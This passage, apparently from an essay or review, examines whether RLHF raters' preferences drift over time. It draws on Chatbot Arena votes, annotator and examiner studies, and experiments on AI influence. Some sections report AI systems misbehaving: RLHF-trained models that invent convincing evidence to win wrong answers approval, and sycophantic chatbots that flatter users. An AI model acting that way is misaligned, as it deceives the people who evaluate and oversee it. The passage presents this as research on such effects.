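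One argument for trusting later preferences is that people generally refine their judgments over time. A rater who has spent a year reading confidently stated mistakes may catch errors that they missed in the first month. In that case, the developer should replace the old labels or give them less weight. Keswani and colleagues suggest that many of their participants could have come to rely on fewer features for a similar reason, since people may start with a complicated rule and simplify it as they work out what they care about. But they also note that mental fatigue could produce the same pattern, in which case the earlier choices would be the better guide. The choices alone do not show which explanation is right, so they want future studies to ask people for their reasons as well.

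The system itself may also have caused the later preferences. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, but seeing them would turn him into a believer who wants more. Showing them loses 100 points of reward at first and gains 100 each time after he becomes a believer. A system that maximises the total of his satisfaction at each moment comes out ahead by the third time, while a system that judges everything by his final preferences has an incentive to convert him from the start. Carroll and colleagues consider ordinary RLHF close to the second system, because raters judge an answer after it has had a chance to persuade or flatter them.

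Raters could be in Bob's position if a year of flattering answers had made them like agreement more. Training on the newest labels would reinforce the flattery that helped produce them, and discounting old labels would make the problem worse. The old labels would be worth keeping because they record what people wanted before the system influenced them. Carroll and colleagues point out that collecting fresh labels at intervals would not necessarily solve the problem, because people whose views have already changed would express the new views again.

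Relying on the old labels also has a drawback. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a developer trains a therapy chatbot on the preferences of Charlie, who at first approves of his own unhealthy ways of thinking. The chatbot keeps encouraging them even if he would otherwise have come to question them. A compromise is to aim for what people would have come to want without the system. The closest available labels might be recent ones from raters who have hardly used it. Carroll and colleagues object that this target leaves out any improvement the system might make to people's judgment. Such raters may also be hard to find once most people use AI systems.

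Kanwal and Tran propose reflection as part of the answer. In their framework, a person looks back over the whole period and considers whether, by their preferences at the end, some readily available alternative would have been better. A fully converted Bob might approve of his own conversion, so reflection cannot be the only test, and Kanwal and Tran combine it with other constraints, including limits on manipulation. To aim for preferences on reflection, developers would need to collect a new kind of label. They could show raters pairs where their earlier and later choices differ and ask which choice they stand by, and why.

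The right target probably depends on the feature. If people have come to prefer shorter answers or fewer bullet points, following their current taste does little harm, wherever it came from. A growing taste for answers that agree with the user deserves more suspicion, because the system may have created it and would benefit from it. Chen and colleagues similarly conclude that whether mixing old and new absolute verdicts helps or hurts depends on the purpose of the label. A developer who stores the date with every label can change the target later, but pooling the labels evenly and discarding the dates fixes it at roughly the middle of the collection period.

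## How far ratings of unchanged models have drifted

A test of the claim that preferences change by much less than raters differ must keep the things being judged fixed and change only the date. Developers seldom ask raters to judge old answers again, so few such measurements exist. The largest comes from Chatbot Arena, where the public judged the same models for months without knowing which models they were.

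### Comparing each pair of models with itself

Visitors to Chatbot Arena can vote for answer A, vote for answer B, call a tie, or choose "both are bad". A vote for A or B is a comparison, while "both are bad" is an absolute judgment, so the same people give both kinds of label on the same material.

Chen and colleagues took the public log of these votes from 1 May 2023 to 14 August 2024 and kept only the votes on pairs of models that did not change. These models were either dated snapshots, which companies publish as fixed versions (such as gpt-4-0613), or open models released once as a downloadable file. The researchers excluded names such as gemini-pro, which a company can reassign to a newer model. That left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs.

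Raw averages from this log are of little use because the models on the site improved so much. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78 percent against a typical one from May 2023. Yet visitors called both answers bad in 19.4 percent of votes in May 2023 and 20.6 percent in August 2024, though the monthly share fell as low as 13.8 percent in between. Either the much better answers satisfied voters no more than the earlier ones had, or voters had become harder to please.

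To find out which, Chen and colleagues compared each pair of models only with itself. For a vote on pair p, they fitted

probability of "both are bad" = α_p + β × (months since May 2023).

Each pair of models has its own baseline α_p, which accounts for how good the two models are. The slope β is the average monthly change within pairs. If voters reject both answers from a pair 12 percent of the time in March and 14 percent in May, that pair pulls β towards one percentage point a month. If a better pair replaces it in June, the switch itself doesn't affect β, because the new pair has its own baseline.

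This design holds the models fixed but not their answers, because each visitor writes a new prompt. A rise in β could therefore come from harder prompts or from a change in how a company ran its model, and the researchers had to check for both.

### Rejections rose by almost two points a month

The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair averaged 17.1 percent and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month (standard error 0.18). In 2024 alone, when visitors cast 92 percent of the votes, it rose by 1.91 points a month.

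When Chen and colleagues estimated each month separately, the share was 6.5 points above its starting level by December 2023 and 17.8 points above it by August 2024. Multiplying the single slope of 1.71 points per month by the fifteen months from May 2023 to August 2024 gives 26 points, which overstates the rise because most of the votes come from 2024, when the share rose faster.

The median pair, weighted by votes, collected its votes over only 2.1 months, so the long trend combines many short, overlapping ones. Fourteen pairs allow a direct comparison because each received at least fifty votes both in May to October 2023 and in February to August 2024. "Both are bad" became more common in all fourteen, and its overall share rose from 15.5 to 23.3 percent. The later votes came 5.3 months after the earlier ones on average, so the share rose by about 1.5 points a month.

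The standard error would have been 0.07, rather than 0.18, if the researchers had allowed only for similarities among votes on the same pair. It is larger because they also allowed for events that affect every vote in the same week, such as news or a temporary change to the site. Votes in the same week therefore tend to move together, which random disagreement as defined here would not produce.

### Prompts, serving and the web page

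Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis in 28 versions, of which the table gives ten.

| Votes or adjustment | Rise in "both are bad" (points a month) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All votes on unchanged pairs | 1.71 | 0.18 |
| Adjusted for the prompt's language and content | 1.63 | 0.15 |
| Easy English prompts, one turn | 1.30 | 0.17 |
| Prompts that recur often | 1.61 | 0.96 |
| Pairs of dated OpenAI or Anthropic snapshots | 1.41 | 0.20 |
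| Pairs of open models | 2.12 | 0.29 |
| Pairs of models with stable answer length | 1.16 | 0.16 |
| Within periods between major changes to the page | 2.61 | 0.48 |
| Within periods between any changes to the page | 1.03 | 0.31 |
| Pairs judged over at least six months | 1.10 | 0.16 |

Visitors may have asked harder questions as they learned what the models could do. The organisation that ran the site used one language model to tag every prompt for seven properties, such as complexity and need for specialist knowledge, so a tag means the same thing in both years. Adjusting for these tags and for language hardly changed the slope. But the tags are coarse. Even with prompt length and the number of turns added, they explain only 2 percent of the variation in votes within pairs, so they may miss most of what makes a prompt hard. Chen and colleagues calculated that if unmeasured features of the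 prompts were as closely tied to the trend as the measured ones, all features together would have to explain 23 percent of the variation before the rise disappeared, about twelve times what the measured features explain.

Missing that much seems unlikely but is possible, and the log contains no text to check it against. The check that comes closest to holding the questions fixed uses prompts that many visitors submit. It gives almost the same slope, but it has so few votes that it is the only one of the 28 versions that can't rule out a slope of zero.

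A company can also run an unchanged model with new hidden instructions or a new limit on length. Such changes would usually alter how much the model writes, so the researchers tracked answer length. Of the 40 models they could check, only eight passed a strict test of stability, and the answers of one popular open model, llama-3-70b-instruct, grew by about 6 percent a month. Among pairs of stable models, the rise was 1.16 points a month, about a third less than the main estimate. These pairs cover different months and models, so the gap doesn't prove that changes in serving caused a third of the rise. A cautious reader could still use roughly one point a month, since that estimate is less likely to reflect such changes.

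The web page changed 56 times, eleven of them substantially. If a new layout had made people press "both are bad" more often, the share of those votes should have jumped on the dates of the major changes. On those eleven dates, the share moved up or down by an average of 1.6 points, the same as on 36 comparison dates. Only two of the eleven moves were statistically significant, and both were decreases.

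### The same voters became harsher

New voters could still explain a rise on the same pairs, so Chen and colleagues followed 24,508 voters who were active for at least a month. Relative to their own earlier votes, the rate at which these voters rejected both answers rose by 1.90 points per month. Among those who voted on the same pair of models more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points per month, though with a standard error of 0.68.

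Later newcomers also had higher standards. For the same pair, the chance that a voter's first recorded vote was "both are bad" rose by 1.25 points for each month later the voter arrived. These voters can't have learned their standards from earlier votes on the site, so they probably formed them elsewhere, perhaps by using better assistants.

Each "voter" in this log is a network address. Several people can share an address, and one person can use several. If newcomers gradually took over old addresses, a rise among newcomers would look like a rise within the same voter. This turnover is unlikely to explain the whole rise within addresses, because that rise is larger than the one among newcomers. Adjusting for how many votes an address had already cast reduces the rise within addresses to 1.50 points a month, which is still larger than the rise among newcomers.

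Seventeen of the eighteen unchanged models with the most data showed a significant rise in "both are bad" ratings on pairs that included them. Someone tracking each model separately would have concluded that those seventeen had got worse. Because the rise was shared across models that had not changed, it counts as drift.

The votes are weaker evidence about the cause of the drift. Average model quality on the site rose almost in a straight line over time (correlation 0.99), so an analysis of the log can't separate the effect of better models from that of anything else that grew over the same months.

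### The ranking held steady in 2024

The additional "both are bad" votes replaced votes for A or B, while ties did not change. Chen and colleagues measured how often the stronger model won among the remaining votes for A or B, counting only pairs whose overall ratings clearly differed. It won 66.7 percent of the time over the whole period. In 2024 the trend in this win rate was 0.00 points a month, with a 95 percent interval of −1.9 to +1.9 points for the total change over 7.4 months. "Both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points over the same months.

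In log-odds, the interval for the stronger model's lead extends about 0.09 in either direction, while the rise from 15.5 to 23.3 percent in the fourteen long-observed pairs is 0.50. One would expect this gap if most of the drift were a change in raters' general standard, which cancels out when a rater compares two answers.

The stronger model's share was less stable in 2023. It fell during the first months to 9.4 points below its May 2023 level, then partly recovered, and from December 2023 it stayed between 4.1 and 6.0 points below that level. The early figures rest on few votes about a small set of early models, so the fall may be weak evidence about voters in general, but it is too large to ignore. A lasting loss of four to six points would be roughly 0.2 to 0.3 in log-odds, more than the shift of 0.12 in the earlier example about length. The case for fixed preferences should therefore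 rely on the 2024 data and not claim that comparisons were stable throughout.

With that restriction, the study supports premise 2 for overall rankings. Even at the fastest rate the interval allows, the stronger model's share would have changed by about three points in a year.

For absolute verdicts, the premise looks wrong. A rise of 14 points in just over seven months is large compared with both the mean of 17 percent and the one difference between voters that Chen and colleagues measure. In the same calendar month, votes from people with at least ten earlier votes were 2.6 points more likely to be "both are bad" than votes from people with fewer. Through drift, the share of such votes rose by the same amount in about six weeks. This drift does not look negligible, though a full test would need the spread of strictness across all individual voters, which Chen and colleagues do not report.

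### A steady ranking can hide changes in what voters like

The study does not show whether voters changed the weight they put on particular features. The stronger model's share is an average over thousands of pairs, so the effects of such a change can cancel out if it helps that model in some pairs and hurts it in others.

With the same rise of 0.12 in log-odds per hundred words in the weight on length, the stronger model's share goes up by about 2.7 points where its answer is a hundred words longer and down by about as much where it is a hundred words shorter. If both cases are equally common, the pooled share doesn't change. If the stronger model writes 50 words more on average, the pooled share rises by about 1.3 points, which is inside the interval that Chen and colleagues found for 2024. A drift of this size could therefore have happened on Chatbot Arena without being detectable in their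 result.

An average can hide disagreement between language groups, as it does in more recent votes from the same site. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, sorted votes from April to July 2025 by the language of the prompt. They then drew two different language groups at random, in proportion to their size, and measured how often the groups' majorities preferred opposite models. For the five most divided pairs of models, this happened 42 to 47 percent of the time, mostly because the majority for English prompts favored one model and the majorities for Chinese, Polish and Russian prompts favored the other.

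These are the extremes among about 250 pairs, and some rest on very few votes. In the most divided pair, the Chinese majority came from five comparisons and the Polish one from seventeen, so chance probably accounts for part of the disagreement. The data also show differences between groups at one time, not drift. But if a single ranking can hide disagreement between English-language and Polish-language voters, it could also hide their preferences drifting apart.

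The Arena log records the length of every answer, so a researcher could estimate for each month how much an extra hundred words helped an answer win. Chen and colleagues use length to check how companies ran their models, but do not report this estimate. The log can't be used to make similar estimates for tone, caution or agreement with the user because it leaves out the text.

The data end in August 2024, and standards may have risen faster or levelled off since then. The voters were volunteers interested in comparing AI systems, and they had no instructions. Developers mostly train on labels from people they have hired and briefed, so evidence about those people has to come from other kinds of research.

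### Annotators who labelled the same texts twice

Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026), in *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, asked whether labelling changes annotators. Their 25 annotators were psychologists, communication experts, teachers, parents and adolescents, five of each. They read invented dialogues in which someone tries to influence a teenager, and marked which of 20 techniques, such as flattery, that person used. Each annotator labelled 30 dialogues in the first week, about 175 others over the next two weeks, and then the first 30 again from scratch. Five annotators labelled each dialogue, so the study has two complete sets of labels for 150 dialogues, made roughly three weeks apart.

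The annotators marked almost the same number of techniques in both rounds, 1,821 in the first and 1,816 in the second. But on average they kept only 65 percent of the first-round labels for a given technique and replaced the rest with others.

Some of this is ordinary inconsistency on a hard task, but the changes did not all cancel out. Annotators marked the technique "Labeling" 46 percent more often than in the first round and "Liking" 25 percent less often, and the most common replacement was "Labeling" for "Liking". Markiewicz and colleagues believe that the annotators were learning to swap a broad, intuitive category for a more specific one. The ten experts went from 2.06 to 2.29 techniques per text, while the fifteen others went from 2.68 to 2.51. The total barely changed because the experts added about 70 labels and the others used about 75 fewer.

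The evidence for a directional shift is suggestive at best. With 20 techniques, a few will show large changes by chance, and the most common replacement happened only 15 times. After the first round, the organisers held a session to clear up misunderstandings. They used none of the texts as examples, but some of the shift may come from clearer instructions rather than practice.

The drift would have been hard to detect from agreement figures. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between annotators went from 0.319 to 0.327, a change too small to distinguish from random variation. Annotators agreed with their own earlier labels more (0.442) than with each other, so some of their disagreement came from lasting differences between people.

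Markiewicz and colleagues also argue that the later labels were better. They gave a language model 30 labelled examples and asked it to find the techniques in the dialogues from the middle two weeks. Its overlap with the annotators' labels was 0.536 with examples from the second round and 0.521 with examples from the first. But the same annotators had produced the answer key after the clarifying session, so the second-round examples may simply match their settled habits more closely. The annotators also reported more effort and frustration at the end, so fatigue could have made the later labels worse.

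A rater's habits can change within a month of starting, so they could shift while a developer is collecting preference labels over six weeks. These annotators categorised single texts, however, so hired raters' preferences between two answers may not shift in the same way.

### What happens when bad examples become rare

Visitors to Chatbot Arena rejected both answers about as often in August 2024 as in May 2023, even though the models had become much better. This resembles a result from experimental psychology. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. After the first 200 dots, the researchers made blue dots rarer for one group and kept the mix the same for the other.

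Students in the first group began calling dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. In the second group, judgments of the first 200 and last 200 dots were almost identical. Tiredness and practice can't explain the change, since both groups had the same amount of each.

The experiment had only 21 usable participants, but Levari and colleagues found the same effect in several variations. Warning people that blue dots would become rarer did not remove it, and neither did paying them to stay consistent. When blue dots became more common instead, people called fewer borderline dots blue. Participants also saw more threat in neutral faces when threatening ones became rare. In the last experiment, participants judged 240 research proposals as an ethics board would. As unethical proposals became rare, they rejected ambiguous ones they would have let through before.

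If raters treat "bad answer" as these participants treated "blue" or "unethical," a mediocre answer will look worse to them each time the models improve. The share of answers called bad could then end up near where it started even though the answers got better, as it did on the Arena. This would apply to absolute verdicts. Levari and colleagues never asked which of two dots was bluer, and nothing in their results suggests that people would have started getting that wrong.

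In Chatbot Arena, seeing a strong model did not make a voter harsher on the next vote (the estimate is −0.11 points for each 100 points of the earlier model's rating, with a standard error of 0.09). This may be only weak evidence against this explanation, because the change in the dot experiment appeared over hundreds of judgments, and a single strong answer might not have much effect.

People don't always broaden a category when examples of it become rare. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) point out that in most studies of visual search, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, because they become more reluctant to report an ambiguous item. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a study of how people detect cancerous blood cells, describes earlier work in which the direction of the effect could depend on whether people were told after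 each judgment if it was correct. Voters on Chatbot Arena get no such feedback, but hired raters sometimes do, when a developer checks their labels against its own. A developer therefore can't assume that its raters will become stricter just because the public did.

### Examiners, who mark under supervision

Exam boards have studied the same problem for longer, because a candidate's result should not depend on the day when somebody marked the script. Researchers in this field often use Rasch models, which are close relatives of the Bradley-Terry model. For marked work, the log-odds of getting the higher of two neighbouring marks are

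candidate's ability − difficulty of the task − examiner's severity.

Severity corresponds to the general standard in the earlier formula for a rater's score, and would also cancel out in a side-by-side comparison. Any variation the model doesn't explain is random marking error, caused for example by a moment's inattention or a generous reading of one paragraph.

Congdon and McQueen (2000) found that raters' severity fluctuated significantly over seven days of marking, and Hoskens and Wilson (2001) found that it drifted across five successive periods. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) followed the examiners of a national writing test in English as a foreign language from 2002 to 2014. Individual examiners were not stable, and their severity and consistency were difficult, though not impossible, to predict from one year's exam to the next.

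Examiners can change how strictly they mark without the exam's overall standard drifting, since some may become stricter while others become more lenient. These changes aren't quite random disagreement either, because each examiner's error is the same across all the scripts they mark.

Markers can become stricter about some features of a text and more lenient about others while the total score hardly changes. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* describes research on the scoring of mathematics and English tests. Mathematics scoring was relatively stable, and markers of short English answers became slightly stricter. On essays, markers became slightly stricter about some qualities and moderately more lenient about others. The cumulative effect on students was less than one point on scales that span 432 to 582 points.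 A scoring company has an interest in reporting that its scores are stable, but the pattern on essays is plausible and relevant to preference data.

Whether one point of extra strictness matters more than random marking error depends on whether the marks are used individually or averaged. If an examiner's marks vary randomly by five points, the extra strictness matters less to a single candidate than the random error does. In an average over 400 scripts, the random error shrinks to a quarter of a point, while the extra strictness still lowers the average by one point.

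Exam boards can keep drift small by training their markers and giving them a detailed marking scheme, whereas Chatbot Arena gives its voters four buttons and no instructions. Hired preference raters fall somewhere in between, because they usually have written guidelines but judge questions of taste that no marking scheme can settle. Their drift therefore has to be measured directly, not inferred from the exam's single point or the Arena's 1.7 points a month.

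## How far AI systems shift the judgments of the people who rate them

Exposure to AI systems may be one reason raters' preferences change, although the Chatbot Arena votes aren't enough to establish this. This kind of drift deserves particular attention because the system can set its direction. New labels can then favour qualities that the current model already has, as in the earlier example of raters who come to like flattery. Preference changes with unrelated causes don't tend to favour those qualities.

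Suppose a model supports a wrong answer with an invented statistic. One rater chooses the answer because they believe the statistic, and would have rejected it had they known it was invented. Another doubts the answer but chooses it because they were told to pick the "more convincing" one. A third has read such answers for months and now likes to see numbers, whether or not they are sound. All three give the same label, but only the third rater's preferences have changed in the strict sense. More time and a search engine would help the first rater but not the third.

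### A common scale for the effects

Experiments on influence report their results in different units, such as points on a rating scale, error rates or standard deviations. To compare them, suppose that raters' leanings towards answer A follow a normal distribution, and that a rater chooses A when their leaning is above zero. If the average leaning starts at zero and moves by d standard deviations,

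share choosing A = Φ(d),

where Φ(d) is the share of a normal distribution that lies less than d standard deviations above its mean. A shift of 0.1 standard deviations moves an even choice from 50 to 54 percent. A shift of 0.2 moves it to 58 percent, and a shift of 0.5 to 69 percent. Clear majorities move less: with a shift of 0.1, 80 percent becomes 83 and 90 becomes 92.

Near an even split, a shift of 0.1 standard deviations is about 0.16 in log-odds. In the earlier example, raters' weight on length changed by 0.12 in log-odds per hundred words, which is about 0.075 standard deviations per hundred words. If approval of an answer rises from 40 to 50 percent, the average judgment has moved by 0.25 standard deviations.

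### Raters who are wrong about an answer

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how often people accept a model's wrong answers before and after it goes through RLHF. In one task, a small version of Llama 2 chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five freelancers who could read the passage had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests. Nobody saw the same question twice or knew whether the model had been through RLHF.

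Training raised human approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness. On the passage questions, the evaluators' error rate rose from 40.8 to 48.2 percent when the reward model was trained on Chatbot Arena votes, and from 42.9 to 58.5 percent when it was trained on judgments of similar question-and-argument pairs. On the programs, which were rewarded for passing two simple tests, the error rate rose from 31.3 to 45.7 percent.

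Wen and colleagues also looked at just the questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Evaluators accepted 46.7 percent of the wrong answers before training with the Arena reward model and 70.2 percent afterwards. With the other reward model, acceptance rose from 41.0 to 65.1 percent, and on programs it rose from 29.6 to 47.9 percent. These are shifts of roughly 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations.

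The trained model invented more believable evidence and contradicted itself less often, so the same evaluators were judging different answers, and their standards need not have changed. The change in answers still biases the labels towards whatever makes a wrong answer convincing, but it isn't drift as defined here, and asking raters to judge saved answers again would not reveal it.

It is less certain how often ordinary training produces such answers. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined that paper's code and found that it cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 percent of the training examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never received the passage at all. A model can't learn to answer correctly without the necessary information, and a reward model that can't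 check facts will tend to reward arguments that merely sound good.

Chandna and colleagues restored the passages, switched to a newer Llama model, let it reason before answering, and repeated the training with the Arena reward model. Accuracy then rose from 49 to 72 percent instead of stagnating. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though it no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. The original result therefore depended on details of the set-up. They also found that the code had cut short about a third of the programming problems, but they did not retrain the model on programs or repeat the human study.

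Critics accept that training on human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead people, but they dispute how strongly that incentive operates in a standard pipeline. The human measurements still show how far convincing wrong answers can sway hurried evaluators, though they are poor evidence of how common those answers are in a competently built system.

### Raters who express the same preference differently

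A rater's choice also depends on how the developer asks for it. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught people a simple delivery game and asked them to compare pairs of short routes. One sensible way to judge a route is by the points it collects, and another is by the quality of the decisions behind it. Buying a lottery ticket that wins, for example, has a good result but may still have been a bad decision. Everyone learned the same point values, so the researchers could change how people judged routes without changing what counted as success in the game.

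When the screen displayed one of these measures beside each route, participants' choices moved towards it, even though nobody told them to use it (about 40 people per group). Training people to apply a measure also shifted their choices towards it (ten per group). Changing only the question had the weakest effect (nine per group). Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" produced a small but statistically significant shift, while asking which path reflected better decision-making produced no significant shift.

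Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report how well each standard predicts people's choices, a measure that does not convert directly into standard deviations. They influenced people deliberately through the interface and did not test whether the effect lasted. An AI system might have a similar effect by accident if its answers draw attention to one quality, for example by listing sources. The researchers also cite experiments in which annotators changed their answers because they believed they were training a system, sometimes overriding their own judgment to teach it a norm.

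Raters may be easy to influence in this way because they are not strongly committed to many of their choices. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 online participants choose between pairs of AI answers and then justify their choices. On four trials per person, the justification page presented the rejected answer as the chosen one. Participants failed to notice 91 percent of these swaps, and some praised details that appeared only in the answer they had rejected.

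The swap came after the choice, so it didn't alter the label. Wu cites earlier work in which people who had accepted a swapped choice between faces carried it over into later choices, but Wu did not test whether this happens with AI answers. The experiment gives stronger evidence that raters often have weak preferences than that an AI system can change them.

Raters' inconsistencies need not cancel out. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that inconsistency in two RLHF datasets tended in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. This compares different sets of annotators, not the same annotators before and after exposure to a system. Inconsistent annotators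 may also hold different views from the rest, so removing them could change the results for reasons other than reduced noise.

### Opinions that move towards the system's

Changes in opinion are closer to changes in preference, although a person can change their mind about a fact and still want the same things. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others received suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had instructed to argue for one side.

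The assistant shifted the opinions in people's posts by about 0.5 standard deviations. It shifted their answers to a later question in the same session by 0.22 standard deviations when the assistant was favourable and 0.19 when it was critical. Less than half of the effect on what people wrote therefore appeared in the opinions they later reported. Some people had accepted suggestions to save time, and the effect on the posts was larger among those who finished quickly.

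Most participants didn't notice the assistant's slant. Even when the assistant argued against their likely opinion, only 30 percent called its suggestions unbalanced. A rater in the same position could not correct for the influence or report it if a developer asked.

In two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* also found a shift in attitudes on other topics, measured in a survey after the writing task. The topics included standardized testing and the death penalty, according to the Science News article *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

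AI systems can also influence simple, non-political judgments. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants decided whether a set of twelve faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their answer in about a third of the trials where the AI disagreed, and almost never when it agreed. Working with the biased AI also increased the bias in their own judgments. The experiment resembles a labelling interface that shows raters a model's answer, which a developer might add to save time.

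Effects are larger when a system tries to persuade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people discussed a British policy with an AI system or a human persuader, typically for 14 minutes. The AI moved agreement by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something else. Elite debaters moved it by 8.3 points. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and typing speed, it did no better than coached debaters, which suggests that much of its advantage came from the quantity of information.

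Part of this influence fades. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that 36 to 42 percent of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o was still present a month later. A rater could produce several batches of labels in that time.

### Whether people come to want what the system offers

The most obvious taste that a system could create is a taste for flattery. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) discussed personal conflicts with chatbots that did or did not side with them. Those whose chatbot sided with them rated its answers as better, trusted it more, and said they were more likely to use it again. They were also less willing to take steps to repair the conflict.

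The higher ratings show that people already like agreement, but not that exposure makes them like it more. Testing that would require the same people to rate similar answers over a longer period. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed 1,400 American adults in four groups, three of which discussed personal decisions with an AI in twelve sessions over three weeks. As the title indicates, the sycophantic version affected how participants experienced dealing with other people. This is a lasting kind of influence, but it is on how people feel about interacting with others rather than on how they choose between two AI answers.

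The best evidence on how people's ratings of an unchanged system shift over time comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted the internal workings of one Llama model to produce five versions, from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version, and participants had short conversations with it every weekday for four weeks, rating it after each session.

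At first, people who used the warm versions rated them 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than other people rated the cold ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions had fallen by 0.17 points a session, and ratings of the cold ones had risen by 0.19. A change in the general standard would have moved both sets of ratings in the same direction, so it can't explain the narrowing. People seem to have changed how much weight they put on warmth, which is the kind of drift that comparisons do not cancel.

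However, participants' preferences drifted away from the system's behaviour, because they tired of warmth as they got more of it. But they also became sadder each week when the conversations ended, especially with the warm versions, and formed stronger intentions to seek AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a split between liking something and wanting it. A preference label given just after reading an answer probably records liking, so labels from these participants would have favoured warm answers less over time, even as the participants grew more attached.

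Helpfulness ratings did not clearly differ between the warm and cold versions at any stage. This gives some support to treating preferences as fixed, because many developers ask raters which answer is more helpful rather than which is more engaging. The support is weaker for developers whose question lets raters reward charm.

### From an experiment to a dataset

The table shows the measured effects on the common scale. The rows for the two studies that report points on a 100-point scale are rough, because they rely on an assumed standard deviation of 30 points for individual ratings.

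| Study | What moved | Shift in standard deviations | An even choice becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | acceptance of wrong answers | 0.48 to 0.62 | 69 to 73% |
| Jakesch and colleagues | opinions in posts | 0.5 | 69% |
| Jakesch and colleagues | opinions in a later survey question | 0.19 to 0.22 | 58 to 59% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | agreement after a persuasive chat | about 0.43 | 67% |
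| Kirk and colleagues | lead of warm over cold models, after four weeks | about 0.23, against warmth | 59% for the cold model |

None of these percentages is a forecast for a preference dataset. If half of the raters have used a system that pushes in the same direction, and 40 percent of the survey effect of 0.2 standard deviations remains when they label, the average shift is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.04 standard deviations. That would move an even choice from 50 to 51.6 percent.

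Even that assumes that opinion alone determines which answer a rater prefers. An opinion about social media is irrelevant to most prompts, and where it matters, raters also care about accuracy and style. If a shift of one standard deviation in the opinion moves a rater's preference between two answers by only 0.3, raters choose the favored answer 50.5 percent of the time.

Repeated exposure could offset the fading. Suppose each month of use adds 0.2 standard deviations and 40 percent of the accumulated effect survives to the next month. The total just after each exposure would then approach 0.33 standard deviations (0.2 / (1 − 0.4)). With half of the raters exposed, and without the reduction for other qualities, a 50-50 choice would move to about 57 percent. This calculation assumes that successive exposures add up. None of these experiments shows that they do, and the participants who tired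 of warm chatbots give a reason to doubt it.

Raters read a convincing wrong answer at the moment they label it, so the effect of deception needs no discount for limited exposure or for fading. The relevant discount is the share of pairs that contain such an answer. If that share is 5 percent, and the wrong answer's chance of winning on those pairs rises from 50 to 73 percent, the average shift across the whole dataset is only about one percentage point, even though most of the labels on those pairs are wrong.

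Most of these numbers may well be too high for working raters. Most of the experiments measured influence within minutes of exposure. The topics also made influence easier. Jakesch and colleagues avoided questions on which people had entrenched views, and the debaters in the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues picked the policies they expected to argue most persuasively. The strongest assistants had instructions to push one side, but most models that raters judge do not. The participants were mostly members of the public doing a single paid task, without the guidelines and checks that a data vendor applies.

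People also do not always act in line with their survey answers. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that AI conversations had sizable effects on behaviour, but its introduction notes that effects on attitudes and on behaviour do not always correspond. A preference label is a small piece of behaviour, so a rater whose opinion has changed may still follow the guidelines.

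Other differences could make the experiments underestimate the influence. A professional rater may read thousands of answers from the same family of models, far more than anyone read in these studies. Hackenburg and colleagues found influence in people who were free to argue back, and raters working to a quota have less time to be critical.

No published study appears to have measured such a shift in the labels of working RLHF raters. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes a way to audit labels for changes in raters' state, but claims only that such bias is plausible and testable. Wu's participants did a realistic version of the task but were not working raters, and Ghafouri and colleagues analysed real RLHF datasets but did not test exposure to a system as a cause.

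*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) used a design that a developer could apply to its own raters. Each participant completed some tasks alone, some after talking to an ordinary chatbot and some after talking to a more sycophantic one, in random order. Raters could do the same and afterwards compare saved answers, some flattering and some not. Repeating the comparisons a few weeks later would show whether any change in what raters want was temporary or lasting.

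## Why random disagreement averages out and a shared shift does not

The experiments on influence suggest that AI systems could shift the average choice of working raters by perhaps a percentage point or two, while those raters disagree with one another on about a third of comparisons. Whether a developer can ignore the smaller effect, as Premise 3 implies, depends on how many labels the developer combines.

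### When a shift overtakes the noise

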